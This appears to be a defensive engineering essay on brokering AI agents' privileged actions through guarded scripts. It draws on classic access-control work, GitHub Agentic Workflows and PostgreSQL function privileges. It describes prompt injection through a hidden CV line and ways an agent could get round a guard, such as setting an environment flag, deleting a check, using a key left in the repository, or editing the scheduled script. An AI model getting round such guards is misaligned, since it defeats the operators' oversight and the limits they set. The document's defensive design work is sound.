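# Letting AI agents request privileged actions through guarded server-side scripts

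## Background: agents, privileges and the confused deputy

An AI agent consists of a language model that acts through tools and the program that runs the model. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and look after servers. Many of these jobs involve privileged changes, which a system reserves for certain accounts, such as altering a customer's balance or a production database (the live one that the business runs on). The simplest way to let an agent make such a change is to give it direct credentials, meaning a key, token or login that it can use on the target system itself. The alternative is to keep the credential away from the agent and have it file a request, which a program running where the agent can't reach it either carries out or refuses. This program, called a guarded script, has the power to make the change but rejects callers and requests outside its purpose. The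 request channel, the guarded script and its rules form a broker between the agent and the target system.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and arguments. The program around the model puts this list in the prompt, along with the developer's instructions and the user's message. When the model's output contains a tool call in an agreed format, the program runs the matching function and appends the result to the text. The model continues from there and may make another call. When a tool uses a database, the program makes the connection, not the model. Hiding the database password from the model therefore gives little protection if the program will use it for any call the model writes.

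### A credit of £40

Take a support agent at a subscription company. After reading ticket 9917, the agent asks for a £40 credit to account 4182.

Every program that connects to the company's database does so under a role, which is an account with its own list of permissions. The agent's role, `support_agent`, can only insert rows into the `credit_requests` table. Tickets reach the agent by another route. Every minute, a scheduler runs the guarded script under a second role, `billing_writer`, which can change balances.

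The script's caller check tests whether whoever started the script had the right to do so. Its request check tests the type, target, size and number of actions requested. The company allows at most £50 per credit and 20 credits a day, and anything larger needs a person's approval. The £40 credit passes if fewer than 20 credits have been issued that day, and the script then writes it to account 4182.

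### Mistakes and prompt injection

An agent with write access can do damage even without an attacker. It may misread the ticket and credit £400, pick the wrong account, or repeat a call that already went through. A coding agent made a similar kind of mistake when it deleted a production database at the company PocketOS. Vague instructions make mistakes more likely, and a powerful credential makes them more damaging. Course slides from UT Austin show a program that gives an agent production credentials and the goal of fixing grades and notifying everyone. The goal doesn't specify which grades to change or what to change them to, so the agent has to decide, and the credentials will work for whatever it picks.

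The other route to harm is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, and a customer who writes to the support agent could do the same.

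The title's comparison is with SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and the attacker types something into a web form that the database then runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values so that the database engine can never treat a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent. As David C puts it, inside the model there is only ever the "next token", the next fragment of text, which the model predicts from a single stream containing both the developer's rules and the customer's ticket.

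This is why an instruction in the prompt can influence the model but can't block an action. Suppose the developer writes that the agent must never credit more than £50. The instruction makes the model more likely to comply. But if the model produces a call for £500 anyway, whether because of a hostile ticket or for no identifiable reason, the program will run the call. In experiments where rules appeared only in the prompt, agents have broken them.

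Developers have partial defences. They can train models to rank instructions above data, mark which parts of the prompt are data, or run a detector over incoming text. David C thinks these are worth having, but he is scathing about filters that block known phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword their attacks. He expects that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That forecast could be wrong, but a company deciding which login to give its agent only needs to know that today's defences sometimes fail.

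### Least privilege and complete mediation

Operating-system designers faced the same problem half a century ago, when they could not trust programs and users to use every right well. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. The paper also sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most here.

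Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused. The insert-only role `support_agent` applies this principle.

Complete mediation means that the system must check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder included access during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. For the subscription company, the script must be the only way to reach the balances. If an old administrator's login is in a configuration file on the agent's machine, the agent could use it to bypass the script and its £50 limit.

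Two more of the principles apply to the credit example. Under fail-safe defaults, the guard refuses a request unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks someone with a legitimate need, who complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets people through unnoticed. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box; in the credit example, large credits also need a human's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight principles as warnings of possible trouble, not as absolute rules.

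They also described the protected subsystem, the ancestor of the guarded script. It is a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data, and outside programs can call them only at specified entry points. Its builder can enforce any rule that can be programmed, such as allowing a file to change only if two users agree.

### Setuid and sudo

Unix gave ordinary users a way to build something like this. *Protection of Data File Contents* (Ritchie, 1979), a patent filed in 1973, starts from a computing centre that records everyone's machine time in one accounting file. Each user should be able to see only their own record, but the file permissions of the day let other users read either the whole file or none of it.

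Ritchie solved this by adding one bit to a program's file, the set-user-ID or "setuid" bit. When the bit is on, the program runs with the identity of its owner, no matter who started it. The owner of the accounting file can then provide a small program that opens the file, checks who started the program, and returns the requested record only if it matches that user. The user never gains the right to open the file, and the program has the owner's identity only while it runs.

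Sudo, which Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer first wrote around 1980 at SUNY/Buffalo, made the idea more general. It lets a user run a command as another user, including the superuser, if a security policy allows it. Sudo checks that policy against the user's real identity and ignores any borrowed one. The owner of a setuid program builds the rules into the program itself, while sudo's administrator keeps them in a policy file, which is easier to change but also easier to make too permissive.

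### The compiler and the billing file

A program that lets others use its owner's rights can let them use those rights for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story of this happening around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and could name a file to receive debugging output.
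2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible they gave the compiler a licence to write files in its home directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL.
4. A user who had come across that name supplied it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
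5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had the right to write to BILL, but the user did not. A confused deputy is a program like this compiler. It has more authority than its caller, and the caller gets it to use that authority for the caller's own ends.

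The story is useful because the obvious repairs, which Hardy went through, work badly. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to want those. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the licence.

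According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two sources, and at one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen boolean operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the user passes the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user who can't write to BILL can't give the compiler a capability to write to that file.

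The guarded script in the credit example is also a deputy. It uses the rights of `billing_writer` to act on values that the agent chose. If a request row could name the table to update, the script would repeat the compiler's error. Even the account number is a name that the caller supplies and the script uses with its own rights. Hardy's remedy doesn't fully apply, because the agent has no right over any balance and so has none to pass to the script. A company could approximate the remedy by issuing, with ticket 9917, a token that permits only a credit to account 4182. Without something like that, the script has to check each request against rules.

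### Permission and authority

Security researchers distinguish a program's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through other programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) traces the distinction to Mark Miller's thesis and proposes formal definitions for it. The Tymshare user had no permission on the billing file but had the authority to destroy it.

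The support agent has no permission to alter balances, but it has authority over every credit the script would accept. At £50 a credit and 20 credits a day, it can issue £1,000 a day with no person involved, to any accounts the request check allows. If a developer raises the script's limit to £500 a credit, the agent's authority grows tenfold, but an auditor who looks only at the database roles will see no change. A broker's safety therefore depends at least as much on what the script accepts as on what the agent's login permits.

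### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

The closest precedent with measurements for splitting an exposed program from a privileged one is OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote login. Its server has to accept connections from strangers on the internet, and it also needs superuser rights, for instance to sign with the machine's private key. In the older design one process did both, so a bug in the code that parsed network traffic could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

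In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server into an unprivileged child process, which handles the network, and a privileged parent process, the monitor. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which performs the operation if the request is valid and shuts down if it isn't. The monitor accepts only a few kinds of request, and which ones it accepts depends on the stage of the login. It never gives the child the private key, but signs the values the child sends and returns the signatures.

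The change modified about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and added roughly 3,000. Afterwards, about two thirds of the code, counting third-party libraries, ran without privilege. A login without compression took 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before, a difference within the measurement error. Provos and colleagues examined five security bugs that had given attackers superuser rights, and argued that none would have done so under the new design, including two discovered after it was built. They also estimated that two thirds of future bugs would not give attackers those rights, but this estimate is rougher because it assumes that errors are spread evenly across the code. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

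They also acknowledged that an attacker who takes over the child can still send requests to the monitor, so that interface becomes the target and needs the most careful audit. The monitor can check a password against the password database, and a compromised child can't make a wrong password right. It is much harder for a billing script to verify that a customer deserves £40, and part of the evidence may be text that the customer wrote.

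### Safe proxies for human operators

Large companies use similar mechanisms to control their own staff's access. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by engineers at Google, describes "safe proxies", through which administrators send risky commands instead of connecting to servers themselves. With one of these, the Tool Proxy, an engineer adds a short prefix to the usual command to send it to the proxy. The proxy logs the call and checks a policy to see whether the engineer belongs to a permitted group. If the command is sensitive, the proxy also waits for approval from a second person in another group. It then runs the command and returns the output. The servers reject administrative actions that arrive by any other path, except through an audited emergency procedure, which Google calls breakglass. This rejection is another example of complete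 mediation, and without it engineers could bypass the proxy's checks.

Google estimates that its wider programme for keeping people from working directly on production systems, which includes the proxies, could have prevented or reduced the impact of about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The estimate concerns people, most of them presumably competent and well-meaning, so it suggests that a broker can be worthwhile for guarding against mistakes alone. But a proxy also needs maintenance, can be a single point of failure, and can have errors in its policy, and engineers resent it.

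Unlike the guarded script, the safe proxy forwards the engineer's identity and acts on the engineer's behalf. According to Google, no request runs under a role belonging to the proxy. This works because engineers have rights of their own. The support agent has no rights over balances, so the script must act under `billing_writer` and, like the compiler, uses authority that its caller lacks.

### Deputies that stay easy to confuse

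An AI agent is also a deputy, and its confusion is harder to fix. David C proposes that designers treat the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy such as Tymshare's compiler, at least in principle, by making it specify whose authority it is using. A language model can't reliably separate its user's instructions from a stranger's text, so in his view designers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion. If the remaining risk is too great for the system, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice.

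He therefore argues that when a model's output triggers tools, the designer should assume the worst damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The designer should also constrain the system with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. He advises logging all tool calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

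He passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The support agent reads customers' tickets, so it should have no more power than a customer, who may request a credit but not grant one. The role `support_agent` fits the rule, but the script departs from it by automatically approving credits of up to £50. These can total as much as £1,000 a day, and the company has to decide whether it can afford to lose that.

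## How a request travels from the agent to the privileged script

To ask for the £40 credit, the model writes a call to a tool, say `request_credit`, with an account, an amount and a ticket number as its arguments. The request then takes this route:

1. The program around the model checks that the arguments have the right form, for example that the amount is a number.
2. The program connects to the database as `support_agent` and inserts a row into `credit_requests`.
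3. The database confirms that this role may insert into that table. It stores the row and adds a request number, the time and the name of the role.
4. The program passes the request number back to the model, which carries on with the ticket.
5. At the next full minute, the scheduler starts the guarded script under `billing_writer`.
6. The script reads every row it hasn't handled yet and begins its checks.

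The agent can't start the script or choose when it runs or with which options. It can only leave a row for the script to read. The company can set this route in advance even though it can't predict the requests. An agent's sequence of tool calls is determined only while it runs, and *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security when agents hand tasks to one another, treats this as a risk because untrusted documents and tool results help shape the sequence.

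### Waiting for an answer or leaving a record

The company chose a deferred design, in which the agent leaves a record and a separate process collects it later. In an immediate design, the agent would call a service that holds the `billing_writer` credential. The service would check the request, make the change and return the result while the agent waited.

Deferral makes the customer wait longer. If the script runs once a minute, a request waits up to 60 seconds, or 30 on average if requests arrive at random moments. An immediate service could probably finish a £40 credit in under a second, but the agent has to wait for it, because the program normally needs the result of one call before the model can write the next. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that shortens such waits by predicting the agent's next actions, running them early on private copies of its files, and publishing their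 effects only if they prove valid. This suits file edits but not payments, which can't be tried on a private copy. If a credit needs a person's approval, an immediate design could hold up the agent for hours.

The immediate design gives the agent better feedback. If the service refuses a request because the account number is wrong, the agent can reread the ticket and correct it. In the deferred design, the agent gets only a receipt, so it might tell the customer that the money is on its way a minute before the script refuses the credit. The company can avoid this by wording the receipt as "recorded, awaiting a decision" and having the script post the outcome on the ticket. But quick, detailed answers also help an attacker. An agent influenced by a hostile ticket could try one amount after another and learn the service's rules from its refusals. An agent whose role can only insert rows can't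 read the outcome.

The two designs also have different attack surfaces. An immediate service has to accept connections from the agent's environment, and the process that reads the agent's input also holds the credential. Its interface resembles the one to OpenSSH's privileged monitor, which Provos and colleagues singled out for the most careful audit. A deferred script needs no open connection to the agent, but it still reads values the agent wrote, so an attacker could use a stored row to trigger a bug in the code that reads it.

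Deferral also lets the script check several requests together. *Cordon* (2026), a paper that proposes transactions for agents, sorts existing defences partly by when they decide that an effect may become permanent. An immediate service decides at each call, so if the agent requests three £50 credits to the same account, the service may have paid two before the third request arrives. A deferred script that finds all three can hold them for a person to review. If the script runs every minute, this works only when the requests arrive between two runs. A script that waited until the agent had finished the ticket would find them all.

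A stored request also helps after a crash. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) requires a durable record of the intended action before any external effect, although its formal model doesn't establish how a system would provide one. The row serves as that record in the deferred design, but an immediate service has to write its own before it acts. Otherwise, if the connection breaks, the agent may not know whether the customer got the money.

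The deferred design seems better for credits, because a minute's delay matters little to the customer and a wrong payment may be hard to recover. An immediate service makes more sense for lookups the agent needs before it can continue, such as an account's current balance.

### Queues, tables, files and pull requests

A deferred request must be stored until the script processes it. The usual ways of storing it differ in what starts the script and in whether the agent can alter the request after sending it.

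| Carrier | What starts the script | What the agent can still alter | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message queue | The arrival of a message | Nothing, if its login only permits sending | Many requests that need action within seconds |
| Database table | A schedule or a database notification | Nothing, if its role can only insert | Changes to data in the same database |
| File | A schedule or the end of the agent's job | Every line, unless another process controls the file | One batch of requests per run |
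| Pull request | A merge, by a person or under a rule | The proposed change, if it can still push to the branch | Code and configuration |

A queue is usually the fastest of these. Many queues guarantee only to deliver each message at least once, so the script may receive the £40 request twice and has to recognise the repeat. Many also delete a message once the script has dealt with it, so the company has to keep a log elsewhere.

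A table keeps a record of past requests. The script can change the balance and mark the request as done in one transaction, so either both changes happen or neither does. Some databases can also restrict an insert to certain columns, so the agent can't supply a false time or role name. But the agent's environment needs a connection to the database, and one mistaken grant to `support_agent` could let the agent do more than insert rows. The company could put the requests in a separate database, but then a single transaction would no longer cover both the request and the balance.

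A file needs no server. But an ordinary file doesn't record who wrote each line, and a process that can add a line can usually change earlier ones too.

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository that other people can inspect before merging it. It shows reviewers exactly which lines would change, so it works well for code changes but is poorly suited to requests for customer credits. It is also slow if the reviewers are busy. Many repositories run automated tests on each pull request, so opening one can execute the agent's code before anyone has read it.

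### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub, which hosts code repositories, has built a deferred design for agents, called GitHub Agentic Workflows, and published its specification. It uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a user opening an issue (a bug report or task). A developer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues or writing tests, and a compiler turns the description into a chain of Actions jobs. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that general release followed on 28 October.

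By default, everything in an Actions job shares one trust domain, meaning its processes can read or alter one another's data. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a March 2026 account of the system's security, explains that in this setup login tokens and keys sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. An agent that followed an injected instruction could find them and publish them in an issue. GitHub therefore assumed that the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would misuse even the channels it was meant to use.

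GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, version 1.29.8, 1 October 2026) describes how a request moves through the system, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the surrounding jobs. For example, an agent might find a memory leak and try to open an issue about it.

1. Before any run, the developer lists the permitted operations, such as creating up to three issues. The compiler generates a schema for each operation, which is a formal description of its fields. An issue must have a title and a body, both text.
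2. When an event triggers the workflow, an activation job checks authorisation and cleans the incoming text.
3. The agent's job starts with read-only permissions. Next to the agent, in a separate container, runs a small server called the gateway. It offers the permitted operations to the agent as tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.
4. The agent calls `create_issue` with a title and a body. The gateway checks them against the schema. If they fit, it adds the type of operation, appends everything to a file as one line of JSON (a text format for named fields), and confirms to the agent that it has recorded the request.
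5. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores so that later jobs can download it.
6. A detection job downloads the artifact and asks a language model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job has no write permissions.
7. If the detection job passes the output, another job with permission to write issues downloads the file. It cleans the text, enforces the limits and asks GitHub's servers to create the issue.

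The guarded script in this design is the program in the last job, which runs after the agent's job has ended. Only changes have to wait for it, because reads follow the immediate design. While the agent works, GitHub lets it read issues and code through a read-only server behind another gateway, which holds the credentials.

The detection job is the weakest of these checks. By default it uses the same kind of model as the agent, and it reads text the agent wrote, so an attacker's instructions could confuse it too. It can't make changes itself, so the worst it can do is let a bad request through to the next job or block a good one. GitHub also provides a warning mode for detection, in which the write job labels a suspicious new issue for review, turns a suspicious push to an existing pull request into a new pull request, and refuses a suspicious merge.

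GitHub also specifies that the write job stops with an error if the artifact is missing, and processes nothing if someone cancels the run during the upload. If one line of the file isn't valid JSON, the job skips it with a warning and carries out the rest, so that one bad line doesn't block valid requests. A billing script should probably fail closed instead, meaning that it refuses when it can't complete a check, because a damaged line could mean that something other than the gateway has written to the file.

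The agent records a code change in its output file, and a separate job opens a pull request with that change, as described in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. The pull request then goes to whoever has permission to merge it. By default, opening the pull request doesn't start the repository's automated tests.

### What the agent finds out, and when

GitHub requires the gateway to enforce some of the limits while the agent is still running, because the agent can't correct mistakes found after it finishes. If a comment mentions 15 people and the limit is 10, the gateway returns both numbers and suggests mentioning fewer, so the agent can fix the comment straight away. An error in the write job would mean running the whole workflow again. The write job repeats the same checks in case someone has tampered with the file.

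Some requests depend on the results of others. An agent may want to comment on an issue that doesn't exist yet and so has no number. GitHub lets it use a temporary identifier, which the write job replaces with the real number after creating the issue. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a second kind of identifier, which the gateway returns for each recorded request. The agent can use it to make one request conditional on another. If the earlier request fails, the write job skips the later one but doesn't undo anything that has already succeeded.

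This second identifier confirms only that the gateway has recorded the request. GitHub's documentation explains this clearly, but its examples are less accurate. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* explains how developers can add their own operations, and its first example sends a message to the chat service Slack. In that example, the agent receives the text "Message sent to Slack!" after its call, although the job that sends the message runs only after the agent has finished. If a company copied this wording for credits, its agent would tell customers about payments that no script had yet approved.

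GitHub says the separation adds one job but gives no figures for the delay, and the specification excludes performance benchmarks. The wait depends mostly on how long the agent keeps running after making the request. A request made at the start of a twenty-minute run waits twenty minutes for the run to end, then waits for the detection job to finish and the write job to start. This delay hardly matters for a documentation fix, but it would matter for a customer waiting in a chat window, unless each ticket had its own short run.

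### Isolation and a single channel

Two requirements in the specification account for most of this structure. AR1, agent isolation, requires that the agent run without write permissions on GitHub. It may have only read tokens, and the credentials for writing must stay in the later jobs. GitHub states the rule for each workflow as an intersection of sets:

permissions(agent's job) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅

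The agent's job has no write permissions, which limits the damage from prompt injection. An attacker who takes over the agent gets read access and needs another weakness to change anything. GitHub applies this rule even to minor tasks. When the agent mentions a person or team in a comment, checking whether it may notify them can require privileged lookups, so the write job does the check later.

A program can verify most of AR1 by reading the permissions in the compiled workflow, which is an advantage over a rule in a prompt, but the check covers only the permissions that the workflow declares. GitHub's `id-token: write` permission gives no power over the repository but lets a workflow obtain short-lived tokens for logging in to cloud providers such as Amazon. If the agent's job has this permission, the agent may have authority over a cloud account and still satisfy the wording of AR1. GitHub's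 compiler responds with a reminder to check the cloud provider's settings. Developers can also give workflows direct write permissions or add their own jobs, and InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the standard protections don't cover either.

The gateway also needs scrutiny because it runs beside the agent. The specification's architecture diagram shows it without access to GitHub's API, but a later passage on threats describes it holding a GitHub token while it searches for repositories in a workspace that the agent can write to. This search is safe only if each directory's settings correctly identify its repository, and the agent could falsify those settings. GitHub now requires the gateway to consult a list written by the compiler before it searches, and to check the target against the permitted repositories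 before it uses the result. A separate requirement, AR4, forbids any path by which the agent could obtain the write job's credentials.

AR2, communication channel integrity, allows requests to reach the write job only through artifact storage, not through environment variables, network connections or shared file systems. GitHub's reason is that artifact storage, unlike the alternatives, makes tampering evident, logs activity and controls access. A single channel also makes the system easier to audit, since a reviewer has only one place to look for requests.

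Artifact storage can show that nobody changed the file after the upload, but not that the gateway wrote every line of it. GitHub acknowledges this limit by having the write job repeat the gateway's checks. AR2 is also harder to verify than AR1 because it depends on people reviewing the compiler's code.

The subscription company's broker would fail AR2 as written, because the agent sends its request to a database over a network connection. If the company configures the table correctly, the broker can still have the properties that GitHub wanted from artifact storage. The insert-only role stops the agent from altering old requests, the database's own columns record who sent each request and when, and the list of roles controls access.

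### The record for the £40 credit

If the company used GitHub's format, it would define a custom operation with three or four named inputs and a separate job that holds the billing credential. The agent's request would then arrive as a line like this:

```json
{"type":"request_credit","account_id":"4182","amount_gbp":"40.00","ticket_id":"9917","reason":"Duplicate charge"}
```

The amount is in quotation marks because GitHub lists only text, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list as input types for custom jobs. The script has to convert the amount to a number and refuse any value that isn't a valid number.

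If nobody has tampered with the file, the line is good evidence of what the agent asked for. But the agent may be mistaken or misled, so the line doesn't show that the request is justified.

| Field | What the script may take from it | What the script must look up |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Which of its fixed operations the agent wants | Whether the company has enabled that operation |
| `account_id` | Which account the agent named | Which account ticket 9917 belongs to |
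| `amount_gbp` | How much the agent asked for | The current limit and the number of credits issued today |
| `ticket_id` | Which ticket to open | Whether the ticket exists and has already led to a credit |
| `reason` | A note for the log | Whether the billing records show a duplicate charge |

The record shouldn't have fields for facts such as the requester's identity or a manager's approval, because the agent could fill them in. The script should take the identity from the database or the workflow run, and the approval from wherever the manager gave it. The schema should reject any field it doesn't list. GitHub does something similar when an agent attaches a pass-or-fail result to a pull request. The developer sets the name of the check in advance, and the agent can't supply one. When the developer has specified how to choose the pull request, the write job also fetches the pull request's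 latest commit from GitHub, even if the event that started the workflow included one, because somebody may have changed the code since.

The company could go further and drop `account_id`, since the script can find the account from the ticket. The agent could not then name the wrong account, although it could still name the wrong ticket. However, keeping the field lets the script refuse the credit if the agent confuses two customers and names an account that doesn't match the ticket.

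## Keeping the agent from running the script itself

To make the guarded script the only route to the balances, the company must keep the `billing_writer` password from the agent. It must also prevent the agent from changing the script or the libraries the script loads, because the scheduler would run the changed code with full rights. Letting the agent start the script is less dangerous, but the agent could then usually choose the script's arguments and environment variables (named settings a program receives when it starts), and a carelessly written script may use these without checking them.

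### A refusal stored next to its key

Suppose a developer at the subscription company wrote a script for staff who issue credits by hand, and put it in a repository where a coding agent also works. It begins like this:

```python
if os.environ.get("BILLING_ADMIN") != "1":
    sys.exit("Administrators only")

key = load_config("billing.toml")["key"]
```

The script exits unless an environment variable marks the user as an administrator. But the agent can read the key for the billing system, which is in `billing.toml` in the same repository. If the agent runs the script without the variable set, the script refuses, and a developer who tests this may conclude that the barrier works.

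Having the script check for an environment flag doesn't stop the agent from running it, because the agent chooses the environment of the commands it runs and can set the flag. A stricter test, such as one that requires a signed token, wouldn't help either, because the agent could delete the test from the file. If the developer made the file read-only, the agent could copy the rest of the code into a new one, or write its own program that uses the key. The billing system makes the change when it receives a valid key, whether or not the test ran.

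This can all happen without an attacker. When someone asks a coding agent to find out why a credit failed, the agent will probably read the error message, find the condition that triggered it and change that condition, because that is how it fixes other bugs.

The developer assumed that people would reach the billing system only through the script. To fix this, the company should first issue a new key and cancel the old one, which remains in the repository's history and in every copy of the repository. The new key should be stored where the agent can't read it. The agent can still read the script's source, because knowing the rules doesn't give it the key.

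The company also has to control which version of the script runs. If the scheduler takes the script straight from the repository and the agent can merge changes there, the agent can remove the £50 limit and the scheduler will still give the changed script the key. Someone other than the agent has to approve each change to the script, its libraries and the file that holds its limits.

### Six boundaries and who enforces them

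A boundary between the agent and the script needs an enforcer that the agent doesn't control. The usual choices are these:

| Boundary | Who enforces it | What the agent would have to break or find |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system user | The kernel, the core of the operating system | A kernel bug, a file with loose permissions, or a program that runs with another user's rights |
| Container (processes with their own view of files and network) | The same kernel, as the container software has configured it | A kernel bug, a shared folder that holds a key, or access to the container software's controls |
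| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones | A hypervisor bug, or a folder or login that both machines share |
| Database role | The database server | A server bug, the other role's password, or a function that runs with the other role's rights |
| Network | Firewalls outside the agent's machine | A permitted service that will relay its traffic |
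| Cloud account | The cloud provider's access control | A login for the other account, or a rule that lets one account act in the other |

Running the agent as a separate user takes the least work of these options. Many coding agents run under their developer's own account, so the kernel lets them read whatever the developer can read. A separate user prevents this, as long as the launcher (the program that starts the agent) doesn't accidentally pass on a key. According to the *EXECVE(2)* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual, a process's open files stay open by default when it executes another program. A launcher that opened the key file and then switched to the agent's user could therefore leave the agent able to read the key. The launcher can also set an attribute called `no_new_privs`, which makes the kernel ignore the setuid bit on programs the agent starts. Sudo depends on that bit,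 so the agent can't use it to gain more rights.

Containers offer more isolation, but coding agents need compilers, interpreters and the repository inside them. Installing all of these again in the agent's container would have duplicated existing set-up work and forced GitHub to open more of the firewall for its Agentic Workflows. GitHub also wanted the agents to have no secrets at all. *Under the hood* describes the compromise: GitHub mounts the runner's whole file system read-only in the agent's container and covers selected paths with empty folders. The keys for the language model and for outside tools stay in other containers.

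This compromise protects only the paths GitHub thought to cover. If a developer's own set-up step leaves a key anywhere else, the agent can presumably read it. An empty container with a list of permitted files would be safer, because any file left off the list would stay hidden from the agent, but it would also break more builds.

Stacking boundaries helps most when different systems enforce them. A container and a separate user on one machine both depend on that machine's kernel, so a single kernel bug may defeat both. For the £40 credit, the database role is the essential boundary because the balances are in the database. The others mainly keep the `billing_writer` password away from the agent. The company could run the scheduler on a separate virtual machine and have the database accept `billing_writer` logins only from that machine's address. The agent then couldn't log in from its own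 machine, even if it found the password in an old log.

### PostgreSQL functions that any role can run

If the company uses PostgreSQL, a developer might move the script into the database as a function, say `apply_credit`, for the scheduler to call. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*, a function normally runs with the rights of whoever calls it. If its author marks it `SECURITY DEFINER`, it runs with the rights of its owner, much like a setuid program. If `apply_credit` is marked this way and owned by `billing_writer`, any role that may execute it can use it to change balances.

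By default, PostgreSQL lets every role execute a new function, because it grants that right to PUBLIC, a name that stands for all roles. The agent could therefore call `apply_credit` with an account and an amount of its choice. The £50 limit would apply only if the developer had put it inside the function and not in the program that normally calls it. PostgreSQL grants PUBLIC nothing on a new table, so a developer who has watched `support_agent` fail to read the balances could easily expect functions to be closed too.

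Revoking the right from `support_agent` has no effect, because PostgreSQL's list of privileges contains only grants. A revocation deletes a matching grant but doesn't record a prohibition. In an example from *checking your privileges* (2024), an owner revokes execution of a function from a role called `lowpriv`. Nobody had granted that role anything by name, so PostgreSQL has nothing to delete, and the role can still run the function through the grant to PUBLIC. The owner has to revoke the right from PUBLIC and then grant it to the roles that need it. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends doing this in the same transaction that creates the function, because otherwise every role can briefly run it.

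An administrator can also change the default permissions for future functions, but it is easy to miss a step. In *Removing the default grant of EXECUTE on functions/procedures to PUBLIC*, Tefft (2024) asked a PostgreSQL mailing list whether his procedure was correct. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that Tefft would also have to repeat the change in each database of the installation.

Trocinski called the open default a security concern in *Why is EXECUTE granted to PUBLIC for all routines?*. Lane defended it, replying that an ordinary function does nothing its callers couldn't do themselves. He added that a function that runs with its owner's rights makes sense only if someone other than the owner will call it, so a default of no access wouldn't be useful there either. He conceded that PUBLIC might be too wide a group.

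His second point is less convincing, because a closed default would at least make the developer name the callers. But the argument suggests a simpler design for the company. The scheduler already logs in as `billing_writer`, so `apply_credit` doesn't need to run with its owner's rights. If the developer leaves out `SECURITY DEFINER`, the agent's call fails at the balance update, even if someone forgot to revoke the right to execute the function.

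### Names that the caller can redefine

Even when only the intended roles can call a function that runs with its owner's rights, a caller may be able to make it use the wrong table. PostgreSQL groups tables into named schemas, and a query can refer to a table without naming its schema. The database then looks through a list of schemas called the search path and uses the first table that matches. Callers can set their own search path, and the function uses it unless its definition specifies another.

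PostgreSQL's documentation illustrates this with a function that checks passwords against a table called `pwds`. Temporary tables have their own schema, which the database searches first by default and nearly anyone can write to. If a caller has created a temporary table called `pwds`, the function reads that table instead and accepts any password in it. A credit function that looked up its limit without naming the schema could fail as Hardy's compiler did, because the name could lead it to a limit that the agent wrote.

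The solution is to set the search path in the function's definition, listing only schemas that untrusted roles can't write to and putting the temporary schema last. If the list omits the temporary schema, PostgreSQL searches that schema first. The company can also revoke the right to create temporary tables, another right that PUBLIC holds by default.

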